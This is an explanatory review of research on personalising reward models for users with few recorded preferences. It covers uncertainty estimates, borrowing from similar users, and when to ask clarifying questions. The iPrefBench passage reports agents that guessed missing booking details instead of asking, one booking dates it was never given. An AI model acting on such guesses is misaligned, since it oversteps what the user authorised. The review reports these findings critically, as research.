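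A summary of Hanne might say that she wants short answers to practical questions but warmer, more detailed ones to personal questions. A single weight on brevity can't represent this difference. Hanne could also read the summary and correct it, which she couldn't do with a latent vector.

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved reward-model accuracy by 11–77% over a shared Bradley-Terry model. These are presumably relative gains, since a 77-point rise would mean the shared model was right less than a quarter of the time. With new users and conversation topics, PLUS was 25% better than the best earlier personalised reward model. The summaries also work with models that the developer can't retrain. When GPT-4o received a PLUS summary, its responses won 72% of comparisons against its default ones.

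PLUS did much worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison. With the 0.5-billion model, it scored 51.8% on UF-P-2, 58.9% on UF-P-4 and 50.7% on PersonalLLM. On all three datasets and with both language models, it beat the shared model by less than 2 percentage points.

Differences in test conditions may explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues used the original code, but their language models were very small, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model may write poor summaries or use them poorly. Their users also supplied only four labelled comparisons, whereas PLUS can draw on conversations and other information about a person. The original PLUS results are more relevant to an assistant with a long conversation history, and Wang and colleagues' results are more relevant to a system that has only a few choices to summarise.

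### Training on synthetic users and testing on real ones

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also puts the user's comparisons in the prompt, but it trains the language model that writes the responses, without a separate reward model. Each training prompt contains a few of a user's comparisons followed by a new question, and training makes the response that this user prefers more likely relative to the other response. Each time a user comes up again, the system draws a new sample of that user's comparisons.

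This takes a lot of data from many users. The researchers knew of no suitable public dataset of everyday questions, so they used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. For their main task, they wrote 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. Language models answered each question from several viewpoints, and a model then chose the answer each persona would prefer. It judged every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the researchers dropped pairs where its choice changed.

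If a user's choices don't fit together, the examples in the prompt don't help to predict the next choice, so the model can't learn to use them. The first personas were too vague to produce consistent choices. If a description didn't mention diet, the same persona might prefer a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. In such cases, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would justify it, so that later choices would agree. Before this step, the choices were on average about as uncertain as a 66/34 split, and afterwards about as uncertain as a 97/3 split.

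Singh and colleagues first tested FSPO on synthetic users who were not in the training data. GPT-4o, given each user's description, preferred FSPO's responses to those of the original 3-billion-parameter model 82.6% of the time. But a model trained with a similar objective and no information about the user won 72.4% of the time. So about 22 of FSPO's 33 percentage points above an even split were possible without personalisation.

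Those FSPO results used eight comparisons per user. With four, the win rate was 72.1%, no better than the unpersonalised model's, and with one it was 65.7%. In another version, the model first wrote a description of the user and then used it to answer, much as in PLUS. This raised the win rate to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% the original model achieved when its prompt contained the user's true description.

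The researchers then recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as its reference set. On 11 further questions, they chose between FSPO's response and a baseline's, shown in random order. They preferred FSPO's response in 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% with a version fine-tuned on the synthetic data. The researchers kept the responses similar in length and format and made sure both offered the same number of viewpoints. This made the comparison fairer but less like everyday use, where people choose their own questions.

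Singh and colleagues' study shows that training on synthetic users can produce responses that real people prefer. It doesn't show how much of that preference comes from personalisation, because the human test left out the unpersonalised model that had won 72.4% of the time with synthetic users. The test could also have shown participants responses based on someone else's choices. If people liked these just as much, the gain would come from generally better responses. Singh and colleagues didn't report this control or a swap test.

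Singh and colleagues compared FSPO with an unpersonalised model on recorded choices from PRISM. FSPO predicted 82.8% correctly and the unpersonalised model 61.7%. FSPO's accuracy is also far above the 64.9% that *One Adapts to Any* achieved for unseen PRISM users. Singh and colleagues describe the test only briefly and don't say whether a user's reference and test comparisons could come from the same conversation. If they could, some of the gain may reflect what the model learned about that conversation rather than about the person.

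## Do uncertainty estimates and similar users make up for thin data?

With only five comparisons from Hanne, a system can track the uncertainty in its estimate of her preferences and fill the gaps with what it has learned about other people. Lee and colleagues designed Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) to do both, because they found that earlier factorised methods estimate each user separately and keep only a single best guess.

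### How VRF gets from comparisons to weights

VRF still scores a response with a weighted sum of basis rewards, but it gets the weights from an encoder. For each reference comparison, the encoder takes the average of the two responses' embeddings, which reflects what the comparison was about, and their difference, which reflects the direction of the choice. It outputs a Gaussian in each of 64 coordinates. The mean estimates where the user's tastes lie, and the variance measures how uncertain that estimate is.

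VRF then multiplies the curves from all the user's comparisons. The result is another Gaussian, whose mean is the average of the separate means, weighted by their precisions (1 divided by the variance). Suppose one of Hanne's comparisons gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1 in one coordinate, and another gives 3 with variance 0.25. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the combined mean is (1 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 2.6 and the combined variance is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

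Each basis reward also has a Gaussian in the same 64 coordinates, which VRF learns during training. To see how well a user matches basis k, VRF computes the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians:

(‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / 64

Here μ stands for the means and σ for the standard deviations. A softmax turns the distances into weights by computing e^(−distance/τ) for each basis, where τ is a constant set by the developer, and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose there were only one coordinate, with basis A centred at 3 and basis B at 1, both as wide as Hanne's curve. The squared distances from her mean of 2.6 would be 0.16 and 2.56. With τ = 1, her weights would be 0.92 on A and 0.08 on B.

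The last step changes the predicted probability. An ordinary factorised model uses only m, the weighted average of the gaps d_k on the basis rewards. VRF also measures how much those gaps disagree:

s² = Σ w_k (d_k − m)²

P(user prefers the first response) = σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and gaps of 2 and −1, the average gap is 0.5, which normally gives a probability of 62%. Both gaps are 1.5 from the average, so s² is 2.25 and the square root in the formula is 1.37. Dividing 0.5 by 1.37 gives 0.36, which lowers the probability to 59%.

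VRF uses the softened probability in its training penalty, which Lee and colleagues call a variance-attenuated loss. In this example, the comparison has about a fifth less effect on the average gap than under the ordinary penalty. Training therefore relies less on comparisons where a user's basis rewards favor different responses.

Training also uses two other terms. One pushes the bases apart so they don't all learn the same style. The other is a KL penalty like VPL's, but it keeps users near the learned bases instead of pulling them all towards the same standard normal distribution. VRF needs no further fitting for a new user. Once the language model has read the reference set, computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds.

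### What VRF's uncertainty measures

VRF's variance falls with every comparison, whether or not the comparisons agree. If the two estimates in the example had been −10 and 3, with the same variances, the combined mean would have been 0.4 and the combined variance would still have been 0.2. The encoder processes each comparison separately, so it can't increase the variance of one estimate when another contradicts it. Entering the same comparison twice would halve its variance without adding any information. This is a practical problem with PRISM, where several comparisons often come from one conversation.

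In Lee and colleagues' earlier example of two PRISM users with ten comparisons each, VRF was less certain about the user with more varied choices. According to the formula, disagreement between the comparisons can't have raised the variance. The encoder must have given wider curves to that user's individual comparisons, perhaps because those pairs were harder to interpret.

The variance also has little effect on the weights, because it enters only through ‖σ_u − σ_k‖². When bases A and B are equally wide, doubling Hanne's standard deviation adds the same amount to both distances, so the softmax weights stay at 0.92 and 0.08. When the bases differ in width, a larger standard deviation shifts weight towards the wider one. If B were twice as wide as A, doubling Hanne's standard deviation would lower her weight on A from 0.93 to 0.90.

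After the softmax, each basis reward has a single weight, so VRF also produces a point estimate. The softening depends on these weights and the basis gaps, but it doesn't depend on how many comparisons the user made. If three choices are enough to put all of a user's weight on one basis reward, s² is zero and VRF doesn't soften the prediction at all.

Spread-out weights are ambiguous as well, since they can reflect either a user's mixed preferences or the system's uncertainty. Suppose one user values both basis rewards equally. For the pair with gaps of 2 and −1, the right prediction is 62%. Another user cares about only one of the two rewards, and the system considers both equally likely. That user picks the first response with probability σ(2) = 88% or σ(−1) = 27%, so the right prediction is the average, 57%. VRF's weights don't distinguish the two users, so it predicts 59% for both. The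 weights also don't show whether to ask a question, which could settle which reward the second user cares about but wouldn't help with the first user.

Softening divides the gap between two responses' scores by a positive number, so it never changes which response scores higher. If it improves pairwise accuracy, it must do so through its effect on training.

### Which parts of VRF help?

Lee and colleagues tested this by removing one component at a time. The table shows accuracy for unseen users on PersonalLLM, which has simulated users, and on PRISM and TL;DR (judgements on Reddit summaries), which have real ones.

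| Version of VRF | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary loss instead of variance-attenuated loss | 92.5% | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| No term pushing the bases apart | 91.4% | 60.8% | 58.2% |
| No KL penalty | 93.5% | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| KL penalty towards a standard bell curve | 91.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| Plain average of the comparisons | 95.0% | 61.8% | 60.6% |

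The variance-attenuated loss adds 3.5 points on PRISM, so softening seems to help training. Weighting each comparison by its precision matters much less. Replacing the product of Gaussians with a plain average lowers the score by 0.1 to 1.0 points, and the full method's results have a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points between runs. On PersonalLLM, a KL penalty that pulls users towards a standard normal distribution does worse than no KL penalty, so a poorly chosen prior can hurt performance.

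None of these versions keeps the encoder and shared bases while replacing each user's Gaussian with a single point, so the ablations can't separate the benefit of representing uncertainty from that of sharing bases across users.

Results for different reference-set sizes suggest that much of VRF's advantage comes from sharing information across users. Lee and colleagues gave VRF 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 comparisons from each unseen PRISM user, and it was the most accurate method every time. Its lead over the best rival, PAL, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points. A method can learn very little about a person from one comparison, so VRF probably gained most of that lead by predicting better for people in general. If accuracy barely fell when VRF was given a different user's comparison instead, the lead would have little to do with the individual.

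Lee and colleagues also checked calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% probability to each of many choices, about 70% of them turn out as predicted. Expected calibration error groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across the groups, so lower is better.

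| Dataset | Shared reward model | VRF |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per seen user | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per seen user | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The improvement on PRISM is large. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user, the error increased slightly, but the increase is well within the variation between runs. VRF ordered about 63% of the pairs correctly in that setting, but its probabilities were so overconfident that its average penalty of −log(probability) was 0.720, worse than the 0.693 that a model would score by always predicting 50%.

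This comparison set VRF against only the shared model, so VRF's better calibration on PRISM could come from personalisation, softening or both. It also pooled all users' predictions, so it didn't test the variance VRF assigns to each user. Lee and colleagues divided unseen PRISM users into three groups by that variance, and VRF outperformed the other methods in all three. To validate the variance, they would need to show that VRF predicts worse for users to whom it assigns higher variance.

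### Learning a starting point

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method in *One Adapts to Any*, uses other people's data to learn good starting weights, then adjusts them to each user with one or a few steps of gradient descent. It has no explicit measure of uncertainty.

MRM's training repeats this adjustment on seen users. For a seen user with 100 comparisons, MRM takes one step from the starting weights using 10 of them and tests the adjusted weights on the other 90. It then changes the starting weights and the basis rewards so that the adjusted weights would have done better. This trains the starting weights to fit users well after one step, rather than before it as in ordinary training.

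Suppose Hanne's weights start at 0.6 on brevity and 0.4 on detail, and she makes the same five choices as in the P-TTT example, four favouring brevity and one favouring detail. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves her weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, whereas LoRe's best fit to the same choices is 1 and 0. Stopping after one step keeps the estimate near the starting point, much as a prior would. For PRISM, MRM's step size is only 0.001, so a user's choices can noticeably change the predictions only if the basis rewards produce large gaps between responses.

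In the ablation on PRISM, replacing the learned start with weights trained separately for each user lowered accuracy for unseen users from 64.9% to 63.1%. This was the largest drop from removing any component.

Another result suggests that personalisation contributes little. With one basis reward, two users can rank responses differently only if their weights have opposite signs, so the model is close to a shared one. Going from one basis reward to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more had no noticeable effect. MRM's training may therefore produce a better model of what people generally like, with a small adjustment for each person.

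### Finding people who made the same choices

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) draws on preference data from particular people instead of the whole population. Its method, Collaborative Preference Learning, builds a graph with a node for every user and every response. A positive link joins a user to each response they chose, and a negative link joins them to each one they rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each user's embedding from the responses they are linked to, and each response's embedding from its users. Two people who have never judged the same pair can then influence each other's embeddings through a third person who has judged some of the same responses as each of them.

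The graph can't score a response it doesn't contain, so CoPL also trains a language model as a reward model. This model has eight small add-on modules, called experts, plus one that all users share. The user's embedding determines which expert to use.

For an unseen user, CoPL averages the embeddings of the seen users who chose at least one of the same responses. It gives more weight to those for whom the graph's predictions better match the new user's choices. Suppose the predictions for one such neighbour give each of Hanne's five choices a probability of 0.7, and those for another give each 0.4. Her five choices together are then (0.7/0.4)⁵ ≈ 16 times as likely under the first neighbour's predictions as under the second's. With a softmax temperature of 1, the neighbours get weights of 94% and 6%. These weights equal the probabilities Bayes' rule would give if Hanne had to be a copy of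 one of the two and both were equally likely beforehand.

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on versions of UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 with 10,000 simulated users. With four types of user and 16 comparisons per user, CoPL predicted 62.6% of seen users' choices. Learning each user's embedding separately, without the graph, gave 56.8%. For unseen users, the weighted average of neighbours gave 61.6%, an unweighted average gave 59.9%, and fitting an embedding to the new user's own choices gave 59.2%.

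The test suits the method very well because, with four types among 10,000 users, each new user has about 2,500 seen users with exactly the same tastes. A real person may have no such match, and any weighted average of seen users lies between them. CoPL also needs people to judge the same responses, but PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a new participant would usually have no neighbours.

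### Adding other people's scores

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The model infers a persona and a list of weighted criteria from three of a user's past comparisons, then scores each response against the criteria. It writes a new list for every prompt, so Hanne's criteria for a spreadsheet formula can differ from her criteria for a condolence note.

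The written analysis varies from run to run, so P-GenRM can write several scoring schemes for the same user and average the scores to reduce this noise. It can also use data from similar users. It groups users by their inferred preferences into 50 clusters, each represented by a prototype, and assigns a new user to the nearest cluster. It then picks the most similar users in that cluster and scores the responses again using those users' past choices.

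The table shows accuracy on PRISM with an 8-billion-parameter model. The standard errors are between 0.6 and 0.9 points.

| Scoring schemes from the user | Schemes from similar users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.7% |

Similar users' preferences are a poor substitute for the user's own. Scoring with only theirs gives 57.7%, 7.6 points below a single scheme based on the user's own choices. Adding eight similar users to 16 schemes from the user gains 1.4 points. But 32 schemes from the user alone do almost as well, so averaging out noise accounts for much of the benefit of combining schemes.

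In P-GenRM, using 16 similar users instead of 8 lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, to below the result with no similar users. The method averages the user's own schemes, averages the similar users' schemes, and adds the two, so the similar users count for half whether there are 8 or 16 of them. The extra eight presumably resemble the user less. The weighting also stays the same however much the system knows about the user, whereas a Bayesian estimate would give other people less weight as the user's own evidence accumulated.

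Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on new users with three past interactions each, using LaMP-QA, a collection of StackExchange questions. Six language models answered the questions, and three models, two of which had also written answers, scored the answers against each asker's stated needs. The researchers compared the resulting ranking of the six models with the rankings that different reward models produced. P-GenRM had an average rank correlation of 0.638, and the next best model, which is far larger, had 0.619. With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation is 0.057. P-GenRM was ahead by that amount in two subject areas and behind by the same amount in the third, so this is little evidence that it adapts better to new people.

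### Guessing a user's opinion of unlabelled responses

PerSPL, from Xu and colleagues, supplements a user's data with extra responses rather than data from other people. Developers can easily generate responses, but asking a user like Hanne about each one takes her time. PerSPL instead predicts which responses she would like and trains on those predictions, known as pseudo-labels.

To label a single response, the system has to determine whether its score is high or low for that user. Ordinary training doesn't make this possible, because it fixes only the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, one pair scored 101 and 100 and another scored 1 and 0, so any cut-off between 1 and 100 would label both responses in the first pair as liked and both in the second as disliked. PerSPL therefore penalises the square of each pair's average score. This moves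 both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5, so a cut-off of 0 separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

Next, PerSPL uses the user's real comparisons to estimate how the probability that a response was chosen rises with its score. It applies this estimate to the unlabelled responses and keeps only the confident predictions as pseudo-labels, for example those with probabilities above 80% or below 20%. It then trains a fresh reward model on the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels, and repeats the process.

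Xu and colleagues tested the two components separately in four settings, two with simulated users and two with Reddit annotators. For seen users, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty on average scores and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. For unseen users, the gains were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0 points, and only the 0.6-point gain had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

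Small gains for new users are expected, because a pseudo-label comes from the model's existing estimate of the user and adds no new information about that person. If the model wrongly estimates that Hanne likes detail, it will label long answers as liked and become more confident in its mistake. Pseudo-labels can still help the model learn the basis rewards, but this would mainly improve results for the users it trains on. When Choi and colleagues trained CoPL's reward model on labels predicted by its graph, accuracy fell slightly, by 1.0 points with two types of user and 0.3 with four.

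Xu and colleagues also tested PerSPL on noisy data by reversing a share of the recorded choices. Its lead over MRM grew with the noise and reached 6.7 points when they reversed half the choices. Records with that much noise contain no information about anyone's tastes, so that 6.7-point lead can't come from better inference about users.

### When a user is unlike the rest

Borrowing from other users can make predictions better on average but much worse for a minority. Suppose nine users in ten have a brevity weight of 0.8, like Hanne, and one in ten has a weight of 0.2. Each user makes five choices like those in the earlier example with one unknown weight, so each time they have a 65% chance of picking the response that suits them better. One system assigns each user to a type by the majority of their own choices. Another uses Bayes' rule to combine those choices with the correct frequency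 of each type.

| Share of users assigned to the wrong type | Own choices only | With the population's proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Common type | 24% | 0.6% |
| Rare type | 24% | 89% |
| Everyone | 24% | 9% |

The second system assigns someone to the rare type only if all five choices favour detail, which happens for 11% of that type's members. Even after 20 comparisons, it would misclassify a quarter of them. The system's assumptions about the population are correct, and an average over all users would show a clear improvement.

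MRM tries to help badly served users by giving more weight during training to people whose choices remain hard to predict after the adjustment step. A user's loss is multiplied by 0.73 if it is 0.5 above a threshold, and by 0.27 if it is 0.5 below. On PRISM, this weighting raised accuracy for unseen users from 64.5% to 64.9% overall, and from 37.2% to 37.9% for the worst-served tenth. The second gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and chance partly determines who falls into the worst tenth.

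When MRM training focused on the hardest tenth of users in each batch instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell both overall and for the worst-served users. A high loss can mean that someone has unusual tastes or that they choose inconsistently, and training harder on inconsistent choices mostly fits noise.

Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy for each cluster of PRISM users. The clusters had between 18 and 930 test comparisons, and accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. Weighting each cluster equally gave an average accuracy of 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% over all comparisons, so the model doesn't seem to be more accurate for larger clusters. But the 65.3% was measured without any scores from similar users, so this analysis can't show how much borrowing them lowers accuracy for a minority. The clusters are also based on the model's own inferences about each person, so someone it mistook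 for a typical user would be counted in a typical cluster.

A more direct remedy is to train a separate model for the minority. *PAFO* (2026) aims to make personalised reward models fairer, and starts from the view that a personalised model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences. It treats that model as the majority's and fine-tunes it on comparisons from the minority to produce a second model. The second model can still use what the first learned about language and common tastes, but the developer must know which training users belong to the minority and have enough of their comparisons.

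Tests with randomly chosen unseen users are unlikely to reveal the problem, because most of those users resemble people in the training data. Lee and colleagues found that seen and unseen PRISM users were distributed similarly across VRF's bases, as expected when both groups come from the same participant pool. A harder test would exclude everyone with a particular taste from training, then measure how many comparisons each method needs before it predicts their choices better than a model fitted to those choices alone.

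## What should a system do when it knows too little about a user?

A system that has five comparisons from Hanne, or none, still has to answer her next question. It can ask what she wants, or guess from other information, such as her past activity or her age. It can also rank responses mainly by the shared reward, or answer without using what it knows about her.

### When is a question worth asking?

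Suppose a system estimates a 62% chance that a user, Hanne, prefers the shorter of two answers about a wine stain. If it shows her that answer, it has a 38% chance of being wrong. A question that would settle the matter is worth asking only if answering it would bother her less than 38% as much as a wrong guess. A wrong guess about length wastes only a few seconds, so the system should guess. If she asks it to book a flight and doesn't give a date, a wrong guess would do far more harm, so the system has more reason to ask. A question about her general tastes can be more useful than one about a single answer, because the system can reuse her reply.

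People seem to want a system to behave differently when the evidence about their preferences is weak. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which reply they preferred. Annotators chose the reply that acted on a preference 90% of the time when the user had clearly stated it, but only 8.5% of the time when the evidence was ambiguous. In the ambiguous cases, most of their other choices were split almost evenly between checking whether the preference still held, asking for more information, and offering options without committing to one. However, the annotators didn't have to answer these questions, so they may have underrated how annoying they would be.

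### Choosing which pairs to ask about

PReF asks a new user 10 to 20 questions, each a choice between two responses, and picks each pair using the answers so far. It looks for the pair whose predicted reward gap could be furthest from the truth, given all the weights that are still plausible. If d is the list of gaps between two responses on the basis rewards, this uncertainty is proportional to

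√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged, and p is the predicted probability that the user chooses the first response in each pair. β is the strength of PReF's penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose Hanne has judged four pairs that differed only in brevity, by 1 point, each with a p of 0.65. Each pair adds 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, to the brevity entry of H. With PReF's β of 0.02, that entry is 0.94, while the humour entry is still 0.02. The uncertainty of a new pair that differs by 1 point is therefore 1/√0.94 ≈ 1.0 for brevity and 1/√0.02 ≈ 7.1 for humour. Because humour is more uncertain, PReF tests it next by generating one response that scores high on humour and another that scores equally low.

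Shenfeld and colleagues report that, with simulated users, 15 pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. Further questions quickly become less useful. On the Attributes data, personalised responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20.

It also helps to choose responses that differ more. In the earlier example with two basis rewards, five comparisons gave a standard error of 0.47 for Hanne's brevity weight. If the responses are four times as far apart, her reward gap grows from 0.6 to 2.4, and she picks the brief one 92% of the time. Each choice is more predictable, so p(1 − p) falls from 0.229 to 0.076. But a given change in her weight now moves the gap four times as much, so the standard error is

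1 / (8√(5 × 0.076)) ≈ 0.20

Moving the two responses even further apart doesn't help. At eight times the original distance, she would pick the brief response 99% of the time, and the standard error would rise to 0.31. A better pair would be one she finds hard to choose between. If the brief response gains 1.6 points on brevity but loses 6.4 on detail, she values the two responses equally (0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 6.4 = 0), and five such pairs give a standard error of 0.11. The system can build such pairs only once it knows roughly how she weighs brevity against detail, which is a reason to choose questions one at a time.

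A user's answer about one preference can also help predict others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then uses each answer to update its estimates of the user's other preferences. It reached 80.8% alignment with users' true preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer interactions.

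### What questions cost

Hanne has to answer 15 comparisons before she gets any benefit. If each comparison shows two 100-word responses, she has to read 3,000 words, which takes about 12 minutes at 240 words a minute.

Asking about each prompt separately would be worse. UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), asks a user questions to find the response they like best in a fixed pool. On one test set, its win rate rose from 52% with no questions to 65% after one and 85% after about five. On another, it needed about 34 questions to reach 86%.

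The system could instead collect comparisons during normal use by showing two answers to the user's own questions. CODuel, the method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, does this and counts every poor answer it shows toward a total loss. It will show a worse pair if it predicts that the user's choice will improve later answers. With simulated students, this lookahead reduced the total loss by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two answers that looked best, and the difference was not statistically significant. Carefully chosen pairs may therefore help much less in normal use than in a separate questionnaire.

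Answers to artificial pairs may also differ from what people want day to day. A choice between a two-line answer and a two-page one shows which extreme Hanne dislikes more, but she may want neither. The setting in which people compare responses also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at comparisons in which the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open platform for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable response more often, by 23 percentage points. Participants in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, preferred the less agreeable one slightly more often. The two datasets also had different people and responses, so the way of asking may explain only part of the gap.

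### Do models recognise when they must ask?

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with phone tasks that leave out details. For example, an agent has to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The user's activity history shows which restaurant is meant, but only the user can supply the time and the number of guests. The benchmark has 130 such tasks across 26 apps, a history of 3,051 events, and a language model that plays the user and answers questions.

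The best of seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 92% of the required actions but fully succeeded on only 48% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, while the other agents asked for 11% to 26%. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing but guessed anyway, and sometimes it never noticed. One agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in.

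Telling agents to clarify the task before starting helped, but they then asked too many questions. Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the missing details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but the share of its requests that obtained a new, necessary detail fell from 60% to 43%. More history helped agents infer habits but did not help them recognise what the history left out.

The benchmark probably overstates the harm of not asking, because its designers tried to make the right values differ from the apps' defaults. It also has only one simulated user, and many of the missing details are facts about an occasion rather than the user's tastes.

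Dey and colleagues found a similar problem with tastes. When the evidence about a preference was ambiguous, eight language models still acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of their replies. The models picked a suitable reply from four options 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but wrote one only 37% of the time. When told which strategy to use, they followed it in 95% of cases. The difficulty is therefore mostly in choosing a strategy while writing, so making that choice in a separate step may help.

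### Guessing before the first choice

A system that has no comparisons from a user can start from a language model's general knowledge. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate a person's likely trade-offs, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. A traveller who would pay 30 francs would be indifferent between two trains if one were 20 minutes faster and cost 10 francs more. The method converts these trade-offs into the means of a prior over the weights the person gives to attributes such as time and price, then updates the prior by Bayes' rule as the person makes choices.

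The table shows how often each prior predicted people's choices before the system had seen any of them, with 100 test users per dataset.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user facts | Prior fitted to other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 56% | 63% | 69% |
| London trips | 22% | 47% | 62% | 71% |
| Cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% |
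| Cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| Electric or petrol car | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 41% | 48% | 46% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 74% |

The prior with user facts beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains slightly overstate the benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on the two travel datasets. The advantage was also short-lived on three datasets, where a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. Measured by log-loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, the prior was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. None of these datasets involves chat responses, so the method may work less well for tastes in writing.

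The language model was also overconfident. The ranges it gave for the trade-offs had to be about 16 times wider before the system could learn well from new choices, so Arcanjo and colleagues set the prior's width themselves.

Giving the model facts about the user improved accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. The largest gain was for London trips, where the facts included whether someone had a driving licence and a car, which limit how a person can travel. For credit cards, the facts covered only age, gender and income, and accuracy fell by 3 points. With 100 users, a drop that small could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support guessing tastes from demographics.

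Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, found that demographics explained little about how PRISM's participants used the rating scale. Of age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency, only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. It explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people's ratings were overall. Two people of the same age and gender may therefore use the scale differently.

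Guesses from a profile can also limit what people are offered. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the share of useful options for a request that appeared in a model's answer. For GPT-5.4-mini, adding a user profile lowered this share from 87% to 47%. The omitted options differed between social groups in ways that amplified stereotypes. Users can't choose options they never see, so later comparisons may never correct the guess.

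### Relying on the shared reward until evidence builds up

A system doesn't have to switch abruptly from the shared reward to a personal one. It can blend them, with the shrinkage described earlier setting the weight ω:

reward = ω × personal estimate + (1 − ω) × shared reward

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of true preferences across users, and V is the squared standard error of this user's estimate.

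The earlier standard deviation of 0.2 for users' brevity weights gives τ² = 0.04. Suppose Hanne's choices suggest that the short answer about the wine stain is 1 point better for her, while the shared reward scores the long answer 1 point higher.

| Hanne's comparisons | Standard error | ω | Blended lead of the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary pairs | 0.47 | 0.15 | −0.69 |
| 50 ordinary pairs | 0.15 | 0.65 | +0.29 |
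| 5 pairs four times as far apart | 0.20 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 20 pairs four times as far apart | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.59 |

After five ordinary pairs, the system still shows her the long answer. With five well-chosen pairs instead, it favors the long answer only slightly, and a few more would change its choice.

Raj used this formula to adjust a shared reward model's scores to each PRISM participant's use of the rating scale. Fitting each person separately reduced the error in predicted ratings by 7.0%, and blending each fit with the population's reduced it by 8.6%. Pairwise accuracy didn't change, because stretching or shifting all of one person's scores leaves their order the same. Part of the gain remained when he shuffled the rewards, because that part came from learning how generous each rater was.

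The blend can hurt if the population is a poor guide. In one of CODuel's tests, two rival methods that start every user from a learned population average closed 23% of the gap between random answers and the best possible ones. A version of CODuel that learned each user from scratch closed 30%. The full method, whose population model also describes how users vary, closed 48%.

CODuel also uses a gate to decide whether to use the population model. Before each choice, one learner predicts it with the population model and another with only the current user's earlier choices. The gate opens once at least eight users have finished and the population model has predicted better on average by a small margin. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, removing the gate made the total loss 13% higher than learning each user's preferences separately. With the gate, the two losses were about equal.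 But because the gate averages over past users, it can open even if the population model suits a minority of users badly.

### Leaving the response untailored

Sometimes a system knows something about the user but should not use it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up someone's past interest in cosmetic surgery. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems tend to return loosely related memories when they should return nothing, which makes such mistakes more likely.

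Personalisation also helps some people much more than others. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), users who gave expressive feedback preferred responses written with their profile 63% of the time, but those who stayed silent preferred them only 40% of the time. These personalised responses did worst on law, shopping and computing. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that putting information about the user into the system prompt lowered the odds of real participants choosing the model by 20% compared with the generic model.

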